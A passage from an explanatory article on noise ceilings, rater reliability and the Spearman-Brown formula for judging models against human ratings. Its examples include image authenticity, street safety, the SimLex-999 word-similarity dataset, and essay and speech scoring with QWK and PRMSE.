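Some of the networks seemed to be tracking quality. VGG19, for example, correlated at 0.56 with the authenticity ratings but at 0.63 with the quality ratings, which it was not trained on. After the researchers removed quality from both its predictions and the authenticity ratings, the remaining correlation was 0.03, and the highest for any network was 0.24. These remaining correlations are also attenuated, probably severely. Removing quality leaves only 29% of the variance in the authenticity ratings, and noise accounted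 for 33% of the original variance, so much of what remains may be noise.

### Street photographs with fewer ratings

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* used nearly the same procedure, with 2,000 random divisions. Participants in 70 sessions looked at photographs of streets in Huddersfield, in northern England, and rated from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel there. The study collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs.

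A single rating of the photographs had a reliability of 0.138, almost twice that of a single authenticity rating. But the ceiling was lower, 0.737 compared with 0.82, because the photographs had an average of 7.4 ratings each, compared with 25 in the authenticity study. If the authenticity study had collected only 7.4 ratings per picture, its ceiling would have been 0.61, and we would expect its best network to correlate with the ratings at 0.47 instead of 0.63.

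Reliability was low because people disagreed about the same photograph and because the photographs differed little in how safe they seemed overall. Two raters of the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The ratings of one photograph had a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, which, with a reliability of 0.138, implies that the true scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4. A set of streets that differed more in how safe they seemed would have given a higher ceiling even if people disagreed just as much.

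The study's classifier sorts each photograph into one of three classes of perceived risk, and its classes correlated at 0.262 with the average ratings. The researchers estimated ceilings for different numbers of ratings per photograph. They used the ceiling of 0.737 for the average number collected, 7.4, and reported that the classifier reached 35% of it. That is the right choice, although treating every photograph as having 7.4 ratings is an approximation, since most had about five.

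The study gives 0.737 as the square root of a reliability of 0.525, but √0.525 is 0.725. The 0.525 follows from the split-half correlation of 0.356, whereas the 0.737 fits the single-rating reliability of 0.138, which implies a reliability of 0.54 for 7.4 ratings. Using 0.725 would change the classifier's share only to 36%.

We can check this share using the individual ratings. When the researchers treated each of the 3,669 ratings as a separate observation, the correlation was 0.125. This should be compared with the ceiling for a single rating, which is about 0.37, and 0.125 is 34% of that. The two raw correlations differ by a factor of two, but dividing each by its own ceiling gives similar estimates of how well the classifier tracks the true scores. Dividing 0.262 by the single-rating ceiling would wrongly have given about 71%.

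Across the 2,000 divisions, the estimated reliability had a standard deviation of 0.030. This measures only how much the estimate depends on which raters are in which half, not the full uncertainty of the ceiling. Averaging over more divisions reduces the effect of the split on the estimate, but it adds no raters or photographs. Resampling the photographs would show how much the ceiling depends on them.

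The researchers in the same study built a second classifier that scored 44% higher than the first on a separate benchmark, then tested it once on the Huddersfield photographs. It correlated with the average ratings at 0.250, no better than the first classifier's 0.262. The two classifiers agreed only weakly with each other, at 0.155. The researchers suggest that we would expect these results if something outside both models limited their correlation with the ratings.

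Rater noise can't be that constraint, because both classifiers were far below the ceiling. Simply averaging their standardised predictions would give a correlation of

(0.262 + 0.250) / √(2 + 2 × 0.155) = 0.34

That is 46% of the ceiling, from two existing classifiers. The researchers' other, more convincing explanation is that both classifiers learned from the same 49 photographs, taken in another country with a different kind of camera.

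### Leaving out one rater at a time

Neuroscientists usually estimate noise ceilings differently. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) helped make the term "noise ceiling" common in their field. In the experiments it describes, people look at a set of images while a scanner records their brain activity. For every pair of images, the researchers calculate how different the two activity patterns are, which gives one table of differences per person. A computer model produces a similar table, and the model's score is the average correlation between its table and each person's.

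This score compares against one person's data, whereas the scores in the image-rating studies compare against the group average. The equivalent for ratings would be to correlate a metric with each rater separately and average the correlations. The expected result for a perfect metric is the square root of the single-rater reliability, regardless of the number of raters.

Nobody has the perfect model, so Nili and colleagues use the group average as a substitute and calculate two bounds on the ceiling. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's data with the average of everyone else's, then average the correlations. This comes out too low because the average of the others still contains noise. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's data with the average of the whole group, including that person. This comes out too high because the person's noise is on both sides of the correlation.

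In the notation used for ratings, with k raters and a single-rater reliability of ρ, the expected values are approximately

lower bound = √ρ × √(reliability of the mean of k − 1 ratings)

upper bound = √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The term (1 − ρ)/k comes from the rater's own noise, which is included in the group average with weight 1/k. With a single-rater reliability of 0.25, the true ceiling is 0.50, and the bounds converge to it as more raters are added.

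| Raters | Lower bound | True ceiling | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The bias is easiest to see when the ratings are pure noise. The lower bound is then correctly about zero, but the upper bound is 1/√k, or 0.50 with four raters. Nili and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data from 12 people and real data from four. With so few people, the gap between the bounds can be wide, and the upper bound alone would be a poor guide to how much a model could still improve.

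The upper bound is still useful because no model can exceed it on the same data, even by fitting the noise. If we standardise each person's data, a model's average correlation with the individuals depends only on how well it correlates with their group average, so the group average itself gets the highest possible score. A metric can, however, exceed the split-half ceiling through luck or shared noise.

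*Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes the upper bound as a score on the same data used for fitting and the lower bound as a score on held-out data. If a model comes close to the ceiling, finding any remaining faults would take more data. Nili and colleagues similarly advise looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1.

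Researchers still calculate the bounds this way. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* calculates them separately for each brain region and each moment of a recording. The noise in these studies includes real differences between people as well as measurement error. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* points out that these differences also keep a perfect model from correlating at 1 with everyone's data.

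These bounds apply to a metric tested against one person's ratings at a time, not against average ratings. For the authenticity ratings, the formulas give a lower bound of 0.22 and an upper bound of 0.33. The best network's correlation of 0.63 is about twice the upper bound because it was measured against the average ratings of 25 people.

A similar mix-up is possible in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. Its 304 participants rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a feature such as a chiselled jawline. The researchers compared language models with the average ratings and calculated two "ceilings". One was the average correlation between each participant and the mean of the others, the lower bound of Nili and colleagues. The other was the square root of the intraclass correlation for the mean ratings.

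Only the second is a ceiling for a model tested against average ratings. The researchers correctly interpret the first as the level of a typical human rater. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations were around or above that level. If single-rater reliability were 0.25, with about 17 ratings per item as in this study, a typical rater would correlate with the mean of the others at 0.46, while the noise ceiling would be 0.92. A model could therefore do slightly better than a typical rater and still reach only about half the ceiling.

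### The missing square root

The last step, taking the square root, is easy to forget because the reliability itself looks like a limit. The physical-descriptions study includes the square root in its equation, its description of the method and its graph of rater reliability, but one sentence mistakenly calls the intraclass correlation itself a "natural upper bound" on the correlation a model can reach.

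*SCRIBE* takes the square root and states the ceiling correctly, and its figures show the effect of leaving the square root out. It compares language models' ratings of how strongly a property applies to a word with the averages of eight human ratings. The context could weaken or strengthen the property. For example, a bus parked at a station suggests less motion than one speeding down a highway.

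| Context | Reliability of the mean | Noise ceiling | Observed correlation | Share of ceiling | Share without the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the property | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 81% | 93% |
| None | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% | 87% |
| Strengthens the property | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 75% | 89% |

Leaving out the square root makes the limit too low, so the models look better than they are. It can also change the ranking of the conditions. The models did worst when the context strengthened the property, but without the square root they would seem to do worst with no context.

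The error grows as reliability falls. At a reliability of 0.81, it inflates a metric's share of the ceiling by about a tenth, but at 0.25 it doubles that share. The street-safety classifier would seem to reach about half its limit instead of a third. The combined authenticity networks, at 0.73, would exceed a supposed maximum of 0.67, which someone could easily mistake for superhuman performance.

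One of SCRIBE's comparisons is between two sets of human ratings, both of them noisy. For words without context, the older set reached 84% of the ceiling and the models reached 80%, so the researchers conclude that their models come close to the agreement between two sets of human ratings. That is correct, but noise accounts for some of the older ratings' shortfall from the ceiling. The models give nearly the same scores every time, so their remaining errors are mostly systematic.

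### How many raters is a model worth?

The SCRIBE researchers also estimate that their models track the human consensus as well as the average of 2.6 to 5.1 people would. We can get nearly the same range from the Spearman-Brown formula by asking how many raters' average would correlate with the true scores as well as the model does. If c is the model's corrected correlation and ρ is the single-rater reliability, that number is

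m = c² × (1 − ρ) / [ρ × (1 − c²)]

The same calculation for the other two studies changes how their results look.

| Model | Single-rater reliability | Share of ceiling | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIBE, without context | 0.40 | 80% | 2.6 |
| Best single authenticity network | 0.07 | 77% | 18 |
| Street-safety classifier | 0.14 | 36% | 0.9 |

SCRIBE and the authenticity network reach similar shares of their ceilings, but matching the authenticity network would take about seven times as many people as matching SCRIBE, because one person's ratings of what looks real correlate so weakly with the consensus. The estimate of 18 people is probably too high, since the network may have learned some of its panel's own tastes. The street-safety classifier can't have benefited in this way, because it learned from other people's ratings of other streets. Its corrected correlation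 of 0.36 is close to the 0.37 expected between one randomly chosen participant's ratings and the true scores.

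## Word similarity ratings: why agreement between two people is not the ceiling

Researchers usually compare a program's word similarity ratings with the average of many people's ratings. That average is far less noisy than one person's ratings, so the ceiling on the program's correlation is much higher than the correlation between two people. Researchers who build language software have often treated agreement between two people as the ceiling. On that view, if two people's ratings correlate at only 0.67, it would seem unreasonable to expect a program to do better.

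In a word-similarity study, people rate how similar the two words in each pair are, and the researchers average the ratings for each pair. A typical model represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. It gives a pair a high score if the two lists are similar. The researchers then correlate these scores with the average ratings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks.

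### The case for SimLex-999

The most popular dataset for this test used to be WordSim-353, which has 353 word pairs. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015) calculated from WordSim-353's individual ratings that two raters correlated at 0.611 on average. A model published in 2012 had already reached a correlation of 0.713 with the average ratings. By the usual standard, models had learned word similarity about as well as the dataset could measure. Yet nobody could use them to produce an error-free dictionary or thesaurus, so Hill and colleagues concluded that the field needed a harder test.

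They also had a better reason for replacing WordSim-353. Its instructions did not separate similarity from association, so raters scored *coffee* and *cup* higher than *car* and *train*, although a car and a train are much more alike.

For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues asked 500 people in the United States to rate 999 word pairs from 0 to 6 for similarity alone. Each person rated 119 pairs, which gave about 50 ratings per pair. They then excluded 99 people, almost all for agreeing poorly with the others, which left at least 36 ratings for every pair. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.67 on average. The models they tested reached correlations between 0.098 and 0.414, and they took the gap between 0.414 and 0.67 as the room for improvement.

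### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

The correlation of 0.67 is between two people's ratings, while the model's 0.414 is a correlation with the average rating. To find the highest correlation a model could reach with that average, let ρ be the reliability of a single rater and R the reliability of the mean rating. We can correlate one rater with another, one rater with the mean of the others, or the true scores with the mean.

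If the raters' noise is independent, the covariance is var(T) in all three cases. The standard deviation is SD(T)/√ρ for one rater, SD(T)/√R for a mean rating, and SD(T) for the true scores. Dividing var(T) by the relevant pair of standard deviations gives the formulas below.

| What is correlated | Formula | SimLex-999, 50 raters |
|---|---|---|
| One rater and another rater | ρ | 0.67 |
| One rater and the mean of the others | √(ρ × R) | 0.81 |
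| True scores and the mean of all raters | √R | 0.995 |

The values always rise in this order. A mean is at least as reliable as a single rating, so √(ρ × R) is at least ρ, and ρ is at most 1, so √(ρ × R) is at most √R. As the number of raters grows, the single-human level approaches √ρ, which is 0.82 here, and the noise ceiling approaches 1.

Two SimLex-999 raters correlate at 0.67, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of 50 ratings a reliability of 0.99. Excluding 99 people left about 40 ratings per pair, but the ceiling is still 0.99. With 40 raters, it would have been 0.99 even if two raters had correlated at only 0.50.

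According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's page on SimLex-999, one rater correlates with the average of all the others at 0.78, slightly below the middle value of 0.81 predicted above. A pairwise correlation of about 0.62 would predict 0.78. The formulas are exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for ranks, especially when a seven-point scale produces many ties. The two published figures may also come from different sets of raters, for example if only one includes the people who were later excluded.

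The formula fits WordSim-353 better. Assuming 13 to 16 raters per pair, it predicts a correlation of 0.76 or 0.77 between one rater and the rest, and Hill and colleagues found 0.756.

The ordering can also expose mistakes in reported figures. For WS-Sim, a subset of WordSim-353, Hill and colleagues report a correlation of 0.667 between two raters but only 0.651 between one rater and the average. If both figures describe the same raters and word pairs, the correlation with the average should be about 0.80, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

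### How much the datasets could still measure

Comparing the models with the noise ceiling gives a different picture of both datasets.

| Dataset and model | Two raters | One rater and the rest | Noise ceiling | Model | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, model from 2012 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 73% |
| SimLex-999, best model in the original paper | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 42% |
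| SimLex-999, model from 2016 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 76% |

The 2012 model accounted for only about half of the true-score variance in WordSim-353, so a better model could score much higher despite the rater noise. In their own test of the 2012 model's published word representations, Hill and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.623.

By the reasoning that led to SimLex-999, models also reached the ceiling on the new dataset almost immediately. The Cambridge page lists a model from 2015, the year the SimLex-999 journal article was published, with a correlation of 0.68, just above the agreement between two raters. But that model tracked the average ratings less well than a typical person does. The highest score on the page, 0.76, comes from a 2016 model that combined several sets of word representations with two dictionaries of word relations, and it is still slightly below the level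 of a single person.

Hill and colleagues recognised that one rater's correlation with the other raters might be a fairer benchmark for a model. They thought it made little difference for WordSim-353, because 0.756 is only marginally above 0.713. That is true of the single-human level, but a model can exceed that level because it can learn from far more text than one person reads, and its scores need not contain one person's quirks.

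Using the wrong ceiling can also lead researchers to blame a model's errors on noisy ratings. In SimLex-999, two raters' scores correlated at 0.79 on the adjective pairs but at only 0.61 on the noun pairs, and the models did better on adjectives too. Noise in the average ratings can't explain the models' poorer results on nouns, because with about 40 ratings per pair the ceiling is above 0.99 for both. Perhaps the similarity of nouns is harder for both people and models to judge.

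Hill and colleagues' objection to the WordSim-353 instructions is much stronger than their argument from rater agreement. They asked 100 new people to rate the same 353 pairs using the SimLex-999 instructions, and the new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.76. A model that reproduced the new similarity ratings exactly would therefore score only 0.76 on WordSim-353. Both sets of averages should be very reliable, so rater noise explains little of the shortfall. The two sets of instructions led people to rate different things, and adding raters would not have changed that.

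### Programs that agree with people better than people agree

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the idea that agreement is an upper limit. A language-processing researcher and a professional search service each looked for papers that stated it and for the sources those papers cited. They found the claim in work by some of the best-known researchers in the field, but none of the papers cited a source.

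Boguslav and Cohen then asked the search service for counterexamples. The service searched the full text of papers through Google Scholar, checked about 100 by hand, and kept the six that reported a program scoring above human agreement and discussed the comparison. These papers covered 20 programs, with tasks that included finding medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks from patient records and detecting misplaced stress in spoken German. For these programs, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median program score was 0.836.

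Boguslav and Cohen argue that these results were not luck, because program scores and human agreement were strongly correlated across the 20 programs, at 0.81. This is weak evidence, because some tasks are easier than others for both people and programs, and that alone would produce a correlation even if each program had exceeded human agreement by luck. Selecting only programs that scored above agreement also contributes to the correlation, because a program with a low score is included only if agreement is even lower.

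The papers also didn't always use the same measure for programs and people. They usually measured programs with F1, which combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. They often measured human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two measures are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text.

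In one of the tasks, reconstructing timelines from clinical notes, a senior annotator settled disagreements to produce the final labels. Many programs matched or exceeded the agreement between two ordinary annotators, but only a few exceeded the agreement between the senior annotator and an ordinary one. We would expect the second level of agreement to be harder to exceed if the final labels are less noisy than an ordinary annotator's.

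Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test the claim without these complications in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled each item yes or no, and the probability of a yes depended on one number describing the item. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the training labels and compared its answers with each annotator's separately. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and an annotator. The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and about 0.35.

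The model agrees with the annotators more often than they agree with each other because its answers don't have their random variation. Suppose each annotator independently has a 70% chance of saying yes to an item. Two annotators then give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always outputs yes agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

In a larger set of simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how random the annotators were and how much their thresholds for saying yes differed. In some conditions they also hid from the model some of the information that the annotators used, and in half they made the model's answers random too. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. It lacked information in all eight losses, and its answers were also random in seven of them. We can't infer from this how often real models beat human agreement, because the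 researchers chose the conditions to include both outcomes. Consistent answers helped the model but weren't essential, since it still won in 20 of the 27 combinations in which its answers were as random as the annotators'.

The annotators' different thresholds for saying yes increased the model's advantage. If one annotator says yes too readily and the other too rarely, a model trained on both learns a threshold in between, which is closer to each annotator's threshold than those two thresholds are to each other.

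Richie and colleagues criticise SimLex-999, arguing that if agreement is not a ceiling, researchers could have kept improving models on the older datasets, with less need to pay for new ratings. They are right about the ceiling, but the older datasets would mostly have rewarded models for learning association, so researchers interested in similarity still needed new ratings.

Richie and colleagues list more than a dozen papers that repeated the mistaken claim after the counterexamples of 2017, including one with Richie himself as first author. Another of these papers, *Card-660* (2018), introduces a dataset of rare words. It gives 0.90 as a "human-level upperbound" and reports that the best standard word representations reached 0.43. Those models had a lot of room for improvement under any definition of the ceiling, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. It matters most when models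 get close to human agreement.

### When agreement does set the limit

When a model predicts one new person's rating, such as how similar a particular reader will find two words, the noise ceiling is the square root of the agreement between two people. For SimLex-999, that ceiling is 0.82. Training the model on more people's ratings may bring its correlation closer to 0.82, but can't raise the ceiling if the model knows nothing about that reader in particular.

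The simulation by Richie and colleagues compared the model with one annotator at a time. Agreement between annotators was 0.16. Kappa behaves much like a correlation when yes-or-no labels are split about evenly, so the noise ceiling was roughly the square root of 0.16, which is 0.40. The model's 0.35 was therefore above human agreement but below the ceiling.

How well a model must do to pass human agreement, ρ, also depends on the target. It must track the true scores better than a typical person does if the target is one person's ratings, but the requirement is much lower if the target is a reliable average. On SimLex-999, a model needs a correlation of only about 0.67 with the true scores to match the published agreement, while a typical rater's is about 0.8.

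### Agreement coefficients and correlations

So far, agreement has mostly meant a correlation between raters, but many papers report only coefficients such as kappa, which count how often raters choose exactly the same category. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) recommend reporting a correlation as well. They examined 135 papers with human evaluations from conferences on natural language generation. Only 24 reported any agreement figure, and most figures were below 0.67, a common threshold for accepting data as reliable.

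Amidei and colleagues argue that low agreement between raters need not mean the raters were careless. People can reasonably differ about how fluent or useful a text is, and a strict judge can still put the texts in the same order as a lenient one. In the Flickr-8k dataset, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Their exact agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.52, but when they disagreed, the same judges were consistently stricter, and Gamma, a measure of rank agreement, was 0.98.

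Correlation is more relevant than kappa for a noise ceiling when the same judges rate every item. A ceiling based on kappa would be too low because it would treat differences in the judges' strictness as noise.

But Gamma is a poor choice for calculating the ceiling. It compares how many pairs of items two judges put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders, ignoring any pair that either judge ties. With only four possible ratings, there are many ties. Suppose one judge gives 50 of 100 descriptions a 4 and the rest a 1, while a stricter judge gives a 4 to only five of those 50 and a 1 to everything else. They never put two descriptions in opposite orders, so Gamma is a perfect 1, even though their Pearson correlation is only 0.23.

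Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that Gamma tends to be higher than other correlation coefficients, but take the 0.98 as a sign that the Flickr-8k ratings are reliable. The 0.98 does show that the experts rarely ranked two items in opposite orders. To calculate the noise ceiling for a metric evaluated with Pearson's correlation, we would need the average Pearson correlation between the experts or a consistency ICC, and either could be much lower than 0.98.

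## Essay and speaking tests: a perfect scorer and a single human

Many writing tests use a computer program to mark essays, often alongside a human marker. Researchers train the program on essays that people have already marked, then compare its marks with human marks on other essays. A program that gave every essay two points more than the human marker did would correlate perfectly with the human marks, but it would pass students who should fail. Researchers therefore usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which also falls when the program's marks are too high, too low, too spread out or too bunched together. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of recent studies, found that QWK was the most common measure.

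### Quadratic weighted kappa

QWK compares the actual disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement expected by chance:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the marks) / (mean squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

Identical marks give a QWK of 1, and marks that agree no better than chance give 0. Because the differences are squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. With some algebra, QWK can be written as the correlation multiplied by a fraction:

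QWK = r × 2 × SD(M) × SD(Y) / [SD(M)² + SD(Y)² + (mean of M − mean of Y)²]

The fraction equals 1 when the program's marks M and the human marks Y have the same mean and standard deviation, and is smaller otherwise. Suppose the marks correlate at 0.90. If the standard deviations match but the program's marks average half a standard deviation too high, QWK is 0.80. If the means match but the program's marks have half the standard deviation of the human marks, QWK is 0.72.

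Like reliability, QWK depends on how much the essays differ. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example in which one rater marks three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another marks them 2, 1 and 3. The raters' QWK is 0.50. If both had given the third essay a 4, it would be nearly 0.79, although they would still disagree by one point on each of the other two essays.

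A common rule is to accept an automated scorer only if its QWK with human marks is at least 0.70. Doewes and colleagues show that the result can depend on how the two human marks for each essay are combined. On one set of essays, the same kind of model reached 0.675 when they averaged the marks and 0.702 when they added them. Rounding is a more likely cause than the change in rating scale they cite, because doubling all the marks doesn't change QWK. The average of 3 and 4 must be rounded to a whole number, while their sum needs no rounding.

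### From a correlation ceiling to a QWK ceiling

Uto derives a ceiling for QWK from the noise ceiling for a correlation, assuming that two people mark each essay and that the program is tested against the average of their marks.

1. Estimate the reliability of the averaged marks, using ICC(1) because different essays have different markers.
2. Take the square root to get the noise ceiling for the correlation.
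3. Convert this correlation to QWK with the formula above.

Uto takes the formula from Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which also measures how closely two sets of numbers match, and treats it as an approximation because essay marks are rounded. If the ideal program's marks have the same mean and standard deviation as the averaged human marks, the fraction is 1 and the QWK ceiling is the square root of the reliability.

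A program that output the true scores exactly would not meet this calibration assumption, because the true scores vary less than the averaged human marks, which also contain noise. Its QWK would be 2R/(1 + R), where R is the reliability of the averaged marks. With a reliability of 0.65, that is 0.79, compared with a ceiling of 0.81. To reach the ceiling, the program would have to stretch its marks until they varied as much as the averaged human ones.

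Uto tested the ceiling at five levels of rater noise in the essay simulation described earlier. The true scores were whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the ideal scorer in the table gave every essay its true score.

| Standard deviation of the noise | QWK of the ideal scorer | Estimated ceiling | Single-human level | QWK between two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
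| 0.50 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 1.00 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2.00 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3.00 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

The estimated ceiling was about 0.01 higher than the ideal scorer's QWK at every noise level. One reason is that the ideal scorer did not widen the spread of its marks. In the noisiest condition, the ideal scorer's QWK was 0.797, far above the 0.482 between two human markers.

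The single-human level is the QWK of a program whose errors are as large as one marker's but unrelated to those of the two people who marked the essay. Uto calls this level the "human-like ceiling", although a program with smaller errors can exceed it. The formula is √(ρ × R), as for the word-similarity ratings, with the same assumption about calibration.

In another 100 simulated datasets with randomly chosen noise levels, the concordance formula's result differed from the actual QWK by 0.005 on average. Uto notes that the formula still needs testing on very skewed marks and very coarse scales.

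### Two essay benchmarks

Uto then calculated the ceilings for two public datasets. ASAP, from the Automated Student Assessment Prize competition, has eight essay tasks with between 723 and 1,805 essays each. ELLIPSE contains essays by people learning English, with separate marks for six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. Two raters marked each essay in both datasets.

The comparison includes a model based on BERT, a language model trained on general text, which Uto trained further on the marked essays. It also includes published results from two stronger systems, NPCR and MTAA. NPCR learns by comparing pairs of essays, and MTAA learns to mark several traits at once. The table shows average QWK across the ASAP tasks and the ELLIPSE traits.

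| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Single-human level | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Agreement between two humans | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger system (NPCR or MTAA) | 0.817 | 0.685 |

NPCR reached 88% of its ceiling and MTAA 84%, so most of the difference between their scores of 0.817 and 0.685 comes from the noisier ELLIPSE marks. Comparing each system with human agreement instead makes MTAA look better, because MTAA exceeds human agreement by 0.18 while NPCR exceeds it by only 0.06. Yet MTAA is slightly further from its ceiling.

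BERT's average of 0.538 on ELLIPSE is higher than the agreement between two markers but lower than one marker's agreement with the averaged marks. It exceeded the two-marker figure on five of the six traits and the single-marker figure on none.

The same thing happens within ASAP. On the fourth task, BERT had a QWK of 0.764, well below the 0.885 that a single human would reach. On the eighth task, its QWK was lower, at 0.723, but slightly above the 0.697 that a single human would reach.

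Part of BERT's shortfall on ELLIPSE comes from calibration. Its marks correlated at 0.571 with the human averages, so adjusting the mean and spread of its marks could raise QWK from 0.538 to about 0.57 without changing the order of the essays. Reaching the ceiling of 0.816 would require a model that judges the essays better.

Uto points out that the results for NPCR and MTAA are not strictly comparable with these ceilings. For some ASAP tasks, the official score is the higher or lower of the two marks, so Uto replaced it with their average. NPCR's developers seem to have used the official scores. MTAA's developers combined ELLIPSE's training and test essays and divided them again, so they tested the model on different essays. These choices could easily produce a difference as small as the one between 88% and 84% of the ceiling.

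A larger concern is bias that raters share, which the calculation counts as reliable agreement. Suppose both ASAP markers learned in training to reward long essays, a habit the wider population of markers doesn't have, and this accounts for 5% of the variance in each mark. The calculated ceiling would still be 0.926, but a program that gave every essay its true score would reach only 0.894.

Uto also checked whether it matters how the ASAP raters were assigned, since the dataset's documentation doesn't explain this. Treating the two columns of marks as the work of one fixed pair of raters changed the reliability by less than 0.0001. The raters may still have differed in strictness, because if many people contributed to each column, strict and lenient raters would be mixed in both and the columns would have nearly the same average.

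### Eighty raters for each speech

ELLIPSE has only two raters per essay, so its ceiling is well below 1. In the ICNALE Global Rating Archive, about 80 trained raters scored each of 140 recordings of spoken English from 0 to 10 on criteria such as fluency. Most of the recordings are by learners from ten places in Asia, and each is the first 90 seconds of a role-play about a part-time job.

In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026), who works for the company Aflo Technologies, used the archive to test a program that scores fluency. The program combines five measurements of each recording, including the share of time spent silent and the average number of words between pauses, with a fluency score from a language model that reads the transcript. Uehara did not fit any part of the program to the human ratings, so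 the program could not have learned this panel's preferences from them.

The mean fluency rating had a reliability of 0.979, which implies a single-rater reliability of 0.371. The noise ceiling and single-human level follow directly:

noise ceiling = √0.979 = 0.99

single-human level = √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60

A single ELLIPSE mark was more reliable, at about 0.50, but the ceiling is much higher here because each recording has 80 ratings instead of two.

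Uehara also measured the single-human level directly. Individual raters correlated with the consensus at 0.62 on average, close to the 0.60 from the formula. The median was higher, at 0.73, because some raters agreed poorly with the others and lowered the average. The formula can't show such differences between raters because it assumes that all raters are equally noisy.

On the 130 learner recordings with usable audio, the program's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.818. This was higher than the correlation for 81% of the individual raters, although the best rater reached 0.88. The program's lead was about 0.20 over the mean rater correlation and 0.09 over the median. The mean describes a rater chosen at random, while the median is a better guide for a testing organisation that already removes its worst raters.

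Dividing 0.818 by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.83. Uehara warns against treating 0.83 as a target set by human performance, because it describes the program. The human correlation to compare with 0.818 is 0.60 or 0.62. If we correct the program's correlation, we must also correct the human one, which gives about 0.61, the square root of 0.371.

The 0.83 is an estimate of the program's correlation with the true scores and could be too low or too high, though Uehara also calls it an upper-bound interpretation of the program's performance. With 130 recordings, the 95% confidence interval for the raw correlation is roughly 0.74 to 0.87.

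The correction changes little here because the ratings are so reliable. At a correlation of 0.83, the program doesn't account for about a third of the variance in the true scores, and rater noise can't explain the gap. By the formula used for the image ratings, the program tracks the true scores about as well as the average of three or four raters, far fewer than the 80 who set the standard.

### Replacing one rater or measuring headroom

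If a program is going to replace one of two human markers, the relevant reference is the single-human level. A program above that level makes smaller errors than the person it replaces, even if it is still far from perfect. The program's distance from the noise ceiling shows how much it could still improve. On ELLIPSE, MTAA exceeded the single-human level on all six traits but remained well below the ceiling on each.

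Agreement between two humans is also a fair reference for judging whether a program can replace a marker, if we test the program against one human's marks. The BERT results in the benchmark table don't meet this condition, because they measure agreement with averaged marks.

Human agreement can be useful even when it isn't the limit. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined 890 QWK results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers to ten questions. Its statistical model included the QWK between human raters for these questions. The ceiling rises with human agreement, so including that agreement can help separate questions that are hard for models from questions with noisy marks.

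A program that passes the single-human level isn't necessarily a fair replacement for a human marker. Different markers make different mistakes, so a student who takes several tests probably won't be affected by the same mistakes each time. A program tends to repeat its mistakes, which may affect one group of students more than another. Uehara checked for this by correlating the speech measurements with the fluency ratings separately for each language background. The correlation ranged from 0.40 for Taiwanese speakers to 0.94 for Thai speakers, but with at most 20 speakers in a group, chance could explain the differences.

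### Estimating error against the true scores

A ceiling shows how well the program could have done against noisy marks. Another approach is to remove the noise from the calculation and estimate how far the program's marks are from the true scores. Shelby Haberman and other researchers at ETS, an American testing organisation, developed a measure for this called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

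PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) / var(T)

PRMSE is 1 for a program that always predicts the true score and 0 for one that gives every essay the average mark.

*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) explains how we can estimate both parts of the fraction without knowing the true scores. Suppose two raters mark every essay.

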